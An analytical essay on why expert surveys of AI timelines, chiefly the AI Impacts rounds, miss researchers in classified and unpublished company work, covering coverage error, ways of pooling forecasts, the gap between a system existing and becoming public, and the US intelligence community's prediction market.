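# How expert surveys of AI timelines miss classified and other undisclosed AI work

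## What AI timeline surveys ask, and of whom

An AI timeline is an estimate of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability, usually given as a probability for each future year. One common way to produce a timeline is to survey people who work on AI about when machines will match or outdo humans, then combine their answers into a single forecast. These respondents know the field mainly from open research and public products, plus whatever their own employer shows them. They don't see other AI work, some of which may be unreleased work inside companies or part of classified government programmes. Officials may legally disclose the content of a classified programme, and sometimes its existence, only to authorised ("cleared") people. It is therefore unclear whether survey respondents can predict when a technology will arrive if others may also be developing it in secret.

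The largest surveys of this kind come from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California. Its *FAQ* on survey methods lists four rounds, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024.

### From author list to forecast

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, an October 2025 journal article by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes the full procedure for the 2022 and 2023 survey rounds in detail.

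"Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI" reports a 2023 survey of researchers who had published in the previous year in one of six venues: the conferences NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI, and the journal JMLR. Statisticians call the list from which a survey draws its sample the sampling frame. When the list omits part of the relevant population, the result suffers from coverage error. A bigger sample does not help, because people who are not on the list have no chance of being invited. The survey could not, for example, have invited an engineer who had spent five years on a classified programme and published nothing.

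Then come the invitations, and most people ignore them. If those who reply hold different views from those who don't, the survey has non-response bias as well. (Grace and colleagues looked for it and found that most groups responded at similar rates.)

The central question is about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists once "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents had to ignore tasks where being human is itself the advantage, such as serving on a jury. They also had to judge what is feasible, regardless of whether anyone adopts it, and assume that science continues without major disruption. Of the 2,778 people who took part in 2023, 1,714 gave answers used in the HLMI forecast. To keep the survey short, AI Impacts put most questions to only some of the participants.

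Nobody answers with a single year. Half the respondents named the number of years until they would put the chance of HLMI at 10%, at 50% and at 90%. The other half received fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and gave a probability for each. Either way the result is three points per person, and three points are not yet a forecast for every year in between. So Grace and colleagues fit a curve through them. They use the gamma distribution, a family of curves suited to waiting times: the cumulative probability starts at zero today and climbs towards 100%, with one adjustable number for the shape of the climb and another for how far it stretches along the time axis. They then average the curves of all *n* respondents, year by year:

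F(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] / n

Fᵢ(t) is the probability respondent *i* gives to HLMI being feasible by year *t*. The headline date is the year when the average, F(t), reaches 50%.

The year in which the combined forecast reaches 50% can differ from the typical respondent's 50% year. Suppose three people put the chance of HLMI by 2040 at 80%, 50% and 5%. The middle person's 50% year is 2040, but the average probability is 45%, so the combined forecast reaches 50% after 2040.

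Equal weighting also means that even the best-informed answer would barely change the average. If one of the 1,714 respondents knew of a hidden programme close to success and answered accordingly, that answer could raise the average for any year by at most 1/1,714, or about 0.06 percentage points.

The form of the question strongly affects the forecast. In 2023, respondents asked when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would reach given probabilities put a 50% chance 17 years away, while those asked how likely it was by given dates put it 34 years away. The published forecast combines both groups. The gap is larger when the question is about jobs. AI Impacts asked a separate group of 774 respondents about "full automation of labour", the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Their combined forecast reached 50% in 2116, compared with 2047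 for HLMI. The two dates should be close, since occupations consist largely of tasks, and Grace and colleagues say they do not know why they aren't. They also note that their respondents are experts in AI research, not forecasting, and caution against treating the predictions as a reliable guide to the truth.

### The surveys so far

Experts were surveyed about AI timelines before AI Impacts began its surveys. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) counts eleven surveys between 2006 and 2019, only four of them published in academic outlets, as well as some older ones. Samples in those years were small and drawn from a mix of sources. Müller and Bostrom's *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (posted online in 2025) reports a survey from 2012 and 2013 that drew 170 responses about the years in which HLMI would reach a probability of 10%, 50% and 90%. Only 29 of the 170 came from the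 hundred most cited authors in AI, according to *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017), Toby Walsh's report on his own survey. Others in the sample specialized in artificial general intelligence (AGI). Members of that subfield might be expected to think their goal was near, and they typically gave earlier dates than the rest of the sample.

Walsh wanted a larger sample with fewer enthusiasts. He surveyed authors from two AI conferences and a robotics group made up of conference authors and fellows of an engineering institute. For comparison, he also surveyed online readers of an article about Libratus, a program that had beaten professional poker players. The experts were more cautious than the readers, so even in these early surveys the predicted date depended on who was asked.

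The 2016 round of the AI Impacts survey went to authors from the 2015 NIPS (now NeurIPS) and ICML conferences. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on that round, reports that 352 of the 1,634 authors contacted replied, or 21%. AI Impacts has since repeated the survey with nearly the same wording, so its rounds can be compared with one another, unlike the older surveys. A 2019 follow-up by Zhang and colleagues is not comparable in the same way because they reworded many of the questions, as AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) points out.

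| When asked | Venues whose authors AI Impacts invited | Respondents | Year in which HLMI reaches 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | NIPS, ICML | 352 | 2061 |
| June–August 2022 | NeurIPS, ICML | 738 | 2060 |
| October 2023 | NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI, IJCAI, JMLR | 2,778 | 2047 |
| December 2024 | the same six | 1,580 | 2042 |

The last row comes from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a report in the Hungarian business press on results that AI Impacts published in September 2026. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%, about half that of 2016. It then removed people whom it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580. By the time the results came out the answers were 21 months old. (Portfolio gives 2059 for the 2022 round where Grace and colleagues give 2060; the difference is probably rounding.)

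The forecast barely changed for six years, then moved thirteen years earlier between the summer of 2022 and the autumn of 2023. A natural explanation is the rapid and very public progress of that year, including the release of ChatGPT. AI Impacts also expanded its sample from two publication venues to six, but that probably doesn't explain the change, because respondents from the four added venues held much the same opinions as those from the original two. If public progress was the cause, respondents revise their dates when they see something new, and how well they revise is limited by what they can see.

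The revision was also uneven. For the 32 specific milestones that appeared in both rounds, such as folding laundry or coding a payment site, the expected date moved earlier by one year on average, while the HLMI date moved earlier by thirteen years. Grace and colleagues also found that the expected dates for 15 of the 18 milestones from 2016 had moved later since then. The HLMI date looks more like a general impression of how fast AI is progressing than a careful adding-up of progress on particular tasks.

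Forecasts also vary with respondents' backgrounds. In 2016, respondents from Asia expected HLMI in 30 years and those from North America in 74, and the 2022 and 2023 surveys found a difference in the same direction. The odd gap between forecasts for tasks and for jobs also persisted in the fourth round, where the 50% date for the automation of all occupations was 2098, 56 years after the date for HLMI.

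### Chosen panels and open platforms

A survey organiser can choose specific forecasters instead of writing to everyone on a list of authors. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) does this with a standing panel of AI experts, and it also surveys experienced forecasters and the general public. The main attraction, as a Bloomberg article carried in Greek by Insider.gr in 2026 explains, is that FRI asks for specific, quantified predictions and measures their accuracy over time. AI Impacts does not track individuals' accuracy in this way. Such tracking helps only indirectly with questions about the 2040s, because a good record on next year's events may not carry over.

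FRI's researchers don't always ask for dates. In late spring 2026, for instance, they asked how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the world's population. When a panel does give dates, a condition in the question can make them seem earlier than they are. Suppose a panellist puts the chance of AGI before 2100 at 80% and, assuming it arrives by then, gives 2050 as the median year. The panellist's overall chance of AGI by 2050 is half of 80%, or 40%, and reaches 50% only later.

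Surveys with hand-picked panels still miss secret work. Organisers can choose only experts they have heard of, and they are unlikely to have heard of someone who has spent a whole career in a classified programme.

Open forecasting platforms such as Metaculus do almost nothing to select their participants. Anyone may register, post a probability and revise it the same day, and the platform combines the current entries into a running forecast. This keeps the forecast more current than a survey that takes 21 months to appear, though it does little to bring in secret information. Someone with a security clearance could sign up but could not lawfully explain an unusual forecast, so other users would see it as just another outlier.

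### Expert views in late 2026

In the autumn of 2026, researchers gave earlier dates than in the surveys and disagreed sharply. Between 1 and 9 October, the trade publication Cybernews polled 103 researchers who had published or contributed to AI papers. Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22.3% thought AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and a further 19.4% within three to five. Yet 52.4% of all respondents thought it would take a fundamental breakthrough. The poll defined AGI as at least matching a well-trained human across a wide range of intellectual tasks, which is a much lower bar than HLMI, and with 103 answers each percentage point is about one person. The poll is weak evidence for any particular date, but decent evidence that researchers no longer agree on whether AGI already exists.

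The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group that Daniel Kokotajlo directs, has published updates as its forecasts changed. Its *AI 2027* scenario of April 2025 had AI automating its own research in 2027. At the end of that year the group moved its dates later, and The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds'* reported a new forecast of 2034 for superintelligence. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, then moved Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. They use the term for a system so useful that an AI company would rather lay off its software engineers than stop using it. In August the same three reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines had become only slightly shorter.

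On 5 November METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, released a report on the AI company Anthropic. Four METR researchers had spent eleven weeks inside the company. They estimated that its AI progress was about twice the historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI systems accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

Five days later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) said that all of them now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slowed development. By this they mean AI so capable that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than have the best human researchers in the world and no AI. They gave probabilities of 35% to 65% that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version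 of their own model had put the probability of a speed-up as large as the one they now infer from METR's figures at under 4%. They named the METR report as the biggest reason they had changed their forecasts.

Others also revised their views. Paul Christiano, who sits on OpenAI's board and was speaking for himself, saw a "reasonable chance" of a disaster with very large numbers of deaths, or the overthrow of a government, within six months. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), which collected such statements, notes that they come from a small circle of people, that many of their premises remain contested, and that even within that circle most expect the extreme risks in a few years, not a few months.

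Many people who read the same evidence closely did not settle on 2027 as their forecast. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in that year at somewhat under 50%. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, objected that METR had studied only the automation of AI research. People with long timelines usually expect the delay to come later, when AI has to gather data and learn skills in other fields, and METR's findings do not address that stage. Ramez Naam argued in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that usage records from inside OpenAI and Google show AI handling far shorter tasks than the forecasts assume. His objection deserves weight because it rests on real work rather than test scores, but he had little or no comparable data from Anthropic, the company METR had examined.

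Both sides were arguing over information that companies had chosen to release. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence in the METR report, saying it could help competitors. The acceleration hardly shows in public models. Peter Wildeford noted, in a comment Mowshowitz quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI improving AI), that it becomes visible only when unreleased models are counted too. Most of the researchers on a conference author list have never used an unreleased model.

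## Which researchers the samples leave out

The AI Impacts surveys' author lists include nearly everyone who recently published at the sampled venues, so they cause little coverage error if the results are meant to describe only that group. If readers take the results as the views of AI researchers in general, the lists miss everyone who does AI research but publishes it only elsewhere or not at all.

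### Who gets onto the list

For the 2023 round, Grace and colleagues collected about 21,800 names from papers published in 2022 at the six venues. One co-authored paper was enough to qualify, so the list included doctoral students as well as heads of laboratories. The team found email addresses for 20,066 of the names, but 1,607 of those addresses failed. That left 18,459 people they could reach, about 85% of the list. The other 15% may not be missing at random, because university addresses often stop working when their owners change jobs. Someone who left a doctorate for a company or a government agency is probably harder to reach than someone who stayed.

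The one-year window probably matters more. A researcher who publishes for ten years and then joins a company that doesn't publish its results drops off the list within two survey rounds. The samples therefore miss many company staff, even when no government secrecy is involved.

Intelligence agency staff and cleared contractors are missing from the samples because they can't submit classified results to a conference. Some military laboratories publish part of their work, though, and their researchers can be invited like anyone else. So can researchers at Chinese universities that do defence work alongside ordinary academic research. A professor at one of these universities might have three conference papers and a secret contract. She would count as fully covered by the survey, while a colleague who works only on the contract would never be invited.

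Conference papers usually print their authors' affiliations, so in principle anyone could count the military and government authors at NeurIPS or ICML. The surveys' own figures don't help much. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022), which reports on the 2019 survey of authors from those two conferences, lists 80% of respondents as working in academia and 35% in industry (some do both). Its table has no row for government or the military. Even a careful count would find only the military researchers who publish, and they are the least hidden.

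### Rules that keep people out or silent

In the United States, people with access to classified information generally have to submit writing that touches on it for official review before they publish. The review can block a paper or discourage people from writing one. A researcher whose result contains nothing secret may still decide that a conference paper isn't worth months of correspondence with the reviewing office, and so never appear on an author list.

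Researchers who are invited may still not take part, because defence organisations may require approval before outsiders survey their staff. Grace and colleagues sent most of their 2023 invitations on 15 October and closed the survey on 24 October, which left little time to get permission from a military bureaucracy. They paid $50 for a task they estimated would take 16 minutes, which is generous for an academic survey, but an employee who needed approval would still find it easiest to ignore the email.

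The US government has long preferred to leave fundamental research unclassified, including research that defence agencies pay for at universities, so many academics with military funding can publish normally and appear on the author lists. This improves the coverage of defence-funded researchers, but it does much less for the coverage of classified work, because a professor funded by a defence agency may not know what the agency builds with the results.

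Companies keep research secret through employment contracts and publication policies rather than classification. Their staff are usually easier to survey than cleared government staff, if the organiser can find them. Organisers who recruit from author lists will find only those whose employers still let them publish.

### Why the published bias checks can't find these people

For each survey, the team tested whether respondents were typical by looking up a sample of people who had not replied and comparing them with people who had, using information found online about the non-respondents. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* reports the 2016 check, Zhang and colleagues report the 2019 check, and Grace and colleagues report the 2023 check.

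| Survey | Non-respondents checked | What the comparison found |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 399 | Small differences in citations, seniority, gender and country of origin |
| 2019 | 446 | Respondents had a lower average h-index (14.4 against 19.7), worked more often in academia (80% against 68%) and were more often doctoral students (33% against 20%) |
| 2023 | 589 | Compared with the overall response rate, people in industry were 61% as likely to reply, women 66%, people with at least 1,000 citations 69%, and people in Asia 84% |

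(The h-index measures how much a researcher has published and how often others cite it. A researcher with an h-index of 14 has 14 papers with at least 14 citations each.)

So the people who answer are somewhat more junior and more academic than those who don't. This distorts a forecast only if junior researchers and academics also give different dates, and mostly they don't seem to. Neither citation count nor time in the field had a significant effect on HLMI forecasts in 2016 or 2023. Zhang and colleagues saw no "concerning levels of response bias", which seems fair for the authors on their list.

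Region is the exception, because in the 2023 survey respondents with a first degree from Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the others did, and people in Asia replied at only 84% of the overall rate. AI Impacts concludes that a survey without this bias would give an earlier date. A rough calculation puts the difference at about nine months. In 2019, 43% of the non-respondents whom Zhang's team checked had a first degree from Asia. If the same was true of the whole 2023 list, and all of these people replied at the 84% rate, they would make up only 36% of respondents. The average expected date would then be too late by 7% of 11 years.

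These checks find a small difference between respondents and non-respondents. But they can't detect coverage error, because both groups come from the same list of authors who have published at a leading venue. If half of the world's AI researchers worked in classified programmes and published nothing, the table above would look the same.

The checks also rely on public information, which in 2016 came from academic websites, LinkedIn profiles and Google Scholar. Researchers who have spent years on secret work leave few traces in these sources, so they would be hard to categorize even if their names reached the list.

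*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns of a more familiar selection problem, that expert surveys may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about what the field can achieve. The 2023 survey provides some evidence against a strong version of this bias. Only 7.6% of respondents said they had previously given "a great deal" of thought to when HLMI would arrive, too few for enthusiasts for the topic to have dominated the sample. But even a survey without this bias could miss the researchers in every classified laboratory.

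### How different the missing people might be

Leaving researchers out biases a survey's forecast only if their answers would have differed from those of the respondents. Nobody can compare the forecasts of researchers with security clearances to those of conference authors, but the surveys do compare some groups that organisers can reach. The differences between those groups give a rough idea of how much the missing researchers' forecasts could plausibly differ.

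Zhang and colleagues found that academic researchers gave slightly longer timelines than other researchers, but the difference was not statistically significant. This is weak evidence about company staff in general, because the industry researchers in the sample were people whose employers had let them publish. Those who work on unreleased models may see things differently.

Researchers missing from the samples may have different timelines from those surveyed. The technology blogger Wladawsky-Berger (2025) contrasts an expert panel's results with public statements by leaders at companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The leaders predicted human-level AI between 2026 and 2029, while the panel expected it to take longer. This is weak evidence about the missing researchers. Company leaders see unreleased work, but they also raise money on the promise of it, and their staff may not agree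 with them.

People closer to the technology don't always give earlier dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median expert said 2030 and the median member of the public said 2037. Superforecasters, who have unusually good records at predicting events of all kinds, gave the earliest date, 2028. An intelligence analyst or a weapons engineer might plausibly give a date at either end of that range.

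The largest gaps are regional. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* reports a 2016 median of 28 years for China and 76 for the United States, a gap about as wide as the one between Asia and North America. In 2019, people with a first degree from Asia gave timelines 49% shorter than those with one from North America, although Zhang and colleagues caution that the result doesn't survive a correction for the number of comparisons they made. If the pattern extends to researchers at Chinese defence-linked universities, including those who are missing would probably make the forecast earlier. But the pattern is based on where people first studied, and many of the Asian respondents in 2016 were by then studying or working outside Asia, so it probably reflects training and outlook more than access to anything secret.

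Finally, Müller and Bostrom put the same questions to people from four different lists in their 2012–13 survey:

| Group invited | Replies | Response rate | Median year for a 50% chance of HLMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 | 49% | 2048 |
| Participants in two conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 | 65% | 2040 |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 26 | 10% | 2050 |
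| The 100 most cited AI authors | 29 | 29% | 2050 |

The median for all 170 replies was 2040. Three of the four groups gave dates eight to ten years later, but the AGI enthusiasts supplied 42% of the replies, and the overall median matched theirs. (Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted the events that the first two groups attended, which probably helps to explain why those groups replied so readily.) Had the survey left out the AGI conferences, the overall median would have been much closer to 2050. Leaving out a group can therefore change a survey's result, by an amount that depends on how large the group is.

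### The size of the error

The standard formula for coverage error multiplies the size of the missing group by how different it is. Call the people on the list "covered" and the rest "missing". Then:

mean of covered − mean of everyone = missing share × (mean of covered − mean of missing)

If *m* is the share of researchers missing from the sample, *C* the mean of the covered group and *M* the mean of the missing group, the mean for everyone is (1 − m)C + mM. The covered group's mean therefore differs from the mean for everyone by m(C − M).

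Suppose 5% of AI researchers are missing from the list, and they expect HLMI ten years earlier than the rest. The survey's mean would then be half a year too late (5% of ten years). That error is much smaller than the 17-year gap that the question's wording produced in 2023.

The error is large only if the missing share is large and the missing researchers' forecasts differ greatly from those of the researchers surveyed. With 20% missing and a gap of 11 years, like the regional gap of 2023, the error is a little over two years. With 40% missing and a gap of 44 years, like the one between Asia and North America in 2016, it is almost 18 years. Nobody knows the missing share, which depends on who counts as an AI researcher and changes over time. It rises if more companies stop publishing, even if no government starts a new programme.

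AI Impacts' published forecast averages probabilities rather than years, and the same formula applies to the probability in each year. Some respondents say that HLMI will never come, which the team records as 100,000,000 years. In a plain average of 1,714 answers, a single "never" would push the date back by about 58,000 years.

Averaging probabilities limits how much a missing group can change the forecast. The 2023 forecast gives a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047. If the missing 5% were all certain that it would arrive by then, including them would raise that probability to 52.5%. The forecast climbs from 10% in 2027 to 50% in 2047, about two percentage points a year on average and probably a little less towards the end. Even in this extreme case, the forecast would reach 50% only a year or two earlier.

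A median usually moves little as well. If the answers of 95 covered researchers are ordered from earliest to latest, the median is the 48th. If five missing researchers are added, all with dates earlier than the 45th answer, the new median falls between the old 45th and 46th answers, no matter how early the added dates are. In a large survey, answers near the middle tend to be close together, so a shift of two or three places in a hundred changes the date only slightly. The median can move much more when the missing group is large, as it would have been if the 2012–13 survey had left out the AGI conferences, or when opinion splits into two camps with few answers in between.

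### What a wider list would repair

Survey teams have already tried to correct some easily fixed forms of undercoverage. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* raised the concern that NIPS and ICML authors represented machine learning but not AI as a whole. It compared its median of 2057 with the medians in Toby Walsh's survey, 2061 for AI experts and 2065 for roboticists, and concluded that its result held up. Expanding from two venues to six in 2023 also made little difference. These comparisons are good evidence that the choice of conference hardly matters, but much weaker evidence about people who attend none of them, because each extension added more people who publish.

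It would be more useful to invite everyone who had published at a leading venue in, say, the past ten years. That would include many of the company researchers who have stopped publishing, along with some people who have moved into government. Organisers would have to find current addresses, and the response rate would probably fall. They could report government and military laboratories separately, which would at least show how many authors from those laboratories are already in the sample. They could also use staff directories or professional associations to find people missing from author lists, although an intelligence agency is unlikely to share its directory.

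A wider list still wouldn't reach people who have never published and whose employers don't disclose their names. Any respondents with security clearances still wouldn't be free to answer fully, because anonymising the results, as AI Impacts does, doesn't remove their legal duty to protect classified information. They could decline to answer, or they could give the date that the open literature supports. The second response would improve the survey's coverage statistics without adding new information to the forecast.

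## What respondents cannot know

A survey that reached every AI researcher in the world could still give the wrong date. If a secret programme is well ahead, and respondents either don't know about it or can't use what they know, their answers will reflect only the public state of the field. An information gap consists of relevant facts that no respondent knows or is free to use. A better list of researchers to survey reduces coverage error but doesn't supply those facts.

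### Why more answers don't help

Each respondent's error has a personal part, such as a hunch or a careless reading of the question, and a part that everyone shares because everyone reads the same papers and uses the same products. If respondent *i* misses the true date by b + eᵢ, where b is the shared part and eᵢ the personal part, the average of *n* answers misses it by

b + (e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ) / n

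The personal errors partly cancel. If they are independent and average zero, the remainder shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, but b stays the same however many people answer.

In Müller and Bostrom's survey, the years respondents named for a 50% chance of HLMI had a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 153 years, largely because some people gave very remote dates. With 170 replies, the average has a random error of about 12 years. With 1,714 replies and the same spread, the error would be under 4 years. But if a secret programme made everyone's date eight years too late, both averages would be eight years too late, even though the larger survey would look more trustworthy.

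Respondents can disagree widely and still all lack the same fact, so their disagreement doesn't measure the error they share. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the 2023 AI Impacts answers and found that the middle half of respondents put the chance of full automation by 2048 between 1% and 60%. Grace and colleagues caution that the confidence interval around their forecast narrowed between 2022 and 2023 because more people answered, not because opinions converged.

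### A cleared researcher gets the survey

Suppose an author invited to take the survey also works on a classified programme and knows it has a system far ahead of anything public. She can't lawfully say so. She can decline the invitation, answer as if she didn't know about the system, or let her knowledge affect her answer.

If a respondent who knows about an undisclosed system declines to answer, or answers from the open literature, the organisers learn nothing about the system. She may also find it hard to answer as if she didn't know about it. *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate* (Mandel, 2019) cites research showing that judges can't effectively disregard inadmissible evidence even when they know they should. Her forecast might therefore be somewhat earlier than if she really didn't know, by an amount no one could measure.

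Suppose she answers honestly and puts a 50% chance of HLMI three years away. The organisers see her early date but not the reason for it, so they cannot distinguish her from the others who gave early dates. Adamczewski's tables show that in 2023 about 15% of the respondents asked to name a year for the 50% point, or roughly 130 people, put it seven years away or sooner.

Her answer would also barely move the average, since she would be one person among 1,714. Some methods of combining forecasts give extreme answers more weight. One is the geometric mean of odds, which converts each probability p into odds, p/(1 − p), multiplies the odds of all *n* people and takes the *n*th root. In Adamczewski's example, changing a pair of forecasts from 1% and 10% to 0.1% and 10% lowers the ordinary average only from 5.5% to 5.05%, but lowers the geometric version from 3.2% to 1.0%.

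In a large survey, pooling forecasts by the geometric mean of odds wouldn't give more influence to a respondent who knows of undisclosed work. If 999 people say 10% and she says 99.9%, the ordinary average is 10.09% and the geometric mean of odds gives 10.08%. If she says 100%, however, the pooled forecast jumps to 100%, whether or not she is right. Adamczewski couldn't apply the method to the AI Impacts data because, in almost any year, many of the respondents' fitted curves are practically at 0 or 1.

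She may also know less than her clearance suggests. People generally get access to particular programmes, not to everything secret, so she could know one system in detail without knowing anything about a rival's. And she may learn little from a system that is far ahead at, say, analysing satellite images about when machines will do every task better than people.

### When a system exists and when the public finds out

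A capability's existence date is when it first exists anywhere, and its public date is when the public learns that it exists. If a laboratory gets a system working in 2031 and keeps it secret until 2034, the existence date is 2031 and the public date is 2034. A third, even earlier date is when someone could have built the system but nobody had. Timeline questions differ in which of these dates they are about, and their wording often leaves this unclear.

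For the 39 individual tasks in its survey, AI Impacts defines "feasible" as meaning that "one of the best resourced labs could implement it in less than a ...". The HLMI question includes the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption." A secret system would therefore count, as would one that could be built but hasn't been. Respondents have to decide for themselves whether the best resourced labs include government laboratories they have never heard of.

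Müller and Bostrom asked by what year respondents would see a given probability "for such HLMI to exist". They defined HLMI as able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical human, a lower bar than AI Impacts sets. On a plain reading, the question is about when HLMI first exists, since the wording doesn't require anyone to announce it. Metaculus users instead forecast when the first general AI system will be "devised, tested, and publicly announced", which is a public date.

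| Source of the question | What has to happen | Would a secret system count? | Could anyone score the forecast? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | Someone could build the system | Yes | Only partly: a public system proves feasibility, but its absence proves nothing |
| Müller and Bostrom | The system exists | Yes | Only partly: a public system gives the latest possible date, not the first |
| Metaculus | Someone develops, tests and announces the system | Not until the announcement | Yes, if people agree that the announced system qualifies |

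Secrecy makes forecasts hard to score because it can hide that HLMI arrived earlier than someone predicted. Suppose one person says that HLMI will exist by 2035 and another says it won't. If nothing public has appeared by 2036, the second person will seem to have been right, but a file declassified decades later could show that the first person was. Asking when HLMI will become public avoids this problem, but leaves out any years in which the system existed in secret.

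Comparing dates from different sources is risky. Grace and colleagues list a Metaculus median of 2031, as of 2025, alongside their own survey's 2047. Metaculus users forecast when a system will become public, while the survey's respondents forecast when one will be feasible. A system can't become public before it is feasible, so this difference alone should make the Metaculus date later, but it is 16 years earlier. Differences in who was asked, when they were asked and what level of AI ability they were asked about must outweigh any delay that Metaculus users expect from secrecy.

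Respondents may not follow the wording closely. The HLMI question contains no instruction about secret systems, and many respondents probably picture a public event such as a product launch. If so, some of the answers are forecasts of when HLMI will become public, and nobody can tell which ones.

### Questions that would separate the two dates

A survey could ask about secrecy directly, for instance with these three questions:

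- What is the probability that a system meeting this definition will exist anywhere by 2035, including in secret?
- What is the probability that the public will have good evidence of such a system by 2035?
- What is the probability that an undisclosed programme is already at least one year ahead of the best publicly known work? At least three years?

The last question is about a secret lead, the time by which an undisclosed programme is ahead of public work. The other two use a fixed year because the answers then have to obey a simple rule:

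P(exists by 2035) = P(public by 2035) + P(exists by 2035 but still secret)

A respondent who gives 34% for existence and 30% for public evidence assigns a 4% probability to a system that exists but remains secret. One who gives 28% and 30% has made a mistake, which an online form could point out immediately. Asking for two years and subtracting one from the other would be less reliable. AI Impacts' questions about tasks and occupations produced dates decades apart for nearly the same event, so a gap of a few years might come from the wording alone.

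If a survey asked respondents how much their forecasts allow for secret AI work, most would be guessing, because they have no access to it. Their answers would still be useful, because nobody knows whether a respondent who says 2040 has allowed for secret work or never thought of it. An analyst with better evidence about secret programmes could also replace the respondent's allowance and keep the rest of the forecast.

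Müller and Bostrom's survey is a loose precedent. It asked which research approaches might contribute most to high-level machine intelligence, and let people tick approaches that weren't on the list. Of the respondents, 23.7% ticked other methods that at least one investigator already knew of, and 32.5% ticked methods that were still completely unknown. These figures suggest that researchers are willing to answer questions about what they don't know. They aren't evidence of secret methods, since an unlisted method may well be published.

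### The intelligence agencies' prediction market

A survey could ask people who can see secret work instead of relying on guesses about it. No one seems to have published an attempt to do this for AI timelines, but US intelligence agencies ran a system on a classified network for about ten years to forecast geopolitical events.

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. If a contract that pays $1 when North Korea tests a nuclear weapon by a given date trades at 60 cents, the price implies a chance of about 60%. The Intelligence Community Prediction Market (ICPM) worked this way from 2010, with points instead of money. *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) reports that it collected about 190,000 forecasts from 4,300 people.

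From 2010 to 2015, the agencies' research arm, IARPA, also ran a forecasting competition between teams of outside researchers. The Good Judgment Project, led by Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, won. Its participants had no classified information, and most of them stated probabilities instead of trading. The project trained them, put some of them into teams and gave its superforecasters more weight. *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014) reports that its best algorithms were on the right side of 50% in 86.2% of daily forecasts.

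Seth Goldstein of IARPA and colleagues then compared the two groups on 139 questions that ran on both platforms between autumn 2013 and early summer 2014. They used the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no event is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 70% for an event that happens scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. The ICPM averaged about 0.23 and the Good Judgment Project's best method about 0.15, which is 34.7% lower.

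David Ignatius had already reported a similar figure in the Washington Post in November 2013. He wrote that the top outside forecasters had done about 30% better than the average for analysts who could read intercepts and other secret data. People have repeated the claim ever since, often citing Goldstein's study as the source. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler both work for Good Judgment, the company that carries on the project's methods. They say they don't know what Ignatius had seen, but they point out that fewer than 20% of Goldstein's questions had closed when the article appeared. They also say that the study had no separate group of superforecasters, and that the winning method combined them with thousands of ordinary participants.

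The most detailed criticism comes from two forum users and a research consultancy (technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb, 2022), in *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*. They point out that the 34.7% reflects differences in how the forecasts were combined as well as in who made them. The project's best method weighted people by past accuracy, expertise and psychological test results, then pushed the combined probability closer to 0 or 1, while the ICPM used the market price. When the project's participants also traded in a market, they did about as well as the ICPM, and a simple average of their forecasts did notably worse. Goldstein's team also picked the best method after seeing the results, although several other methods came within 2% of it.

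This criticism seems right to me as far as the 30% claim goes, but the tie between the two markets is still surprising.

The analysts had access to secret information and the outsiders didn't, yet the analysts' market was no more accurate. Either the secrets added little on these questions, or the outsiders made up for not having them in some other way. The outsiders may have been more skilled. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2016) reports that the advantage of elite forecasters over less accurate ones was substantially larger than the difference between markets and polls. The analysts may also have been forecasting outside their own fields. Christian Ruhl, commenting on the review by technicalities and colleagues, notes that an expert on the Horn of Africa may have been betting on the price of the rouble.

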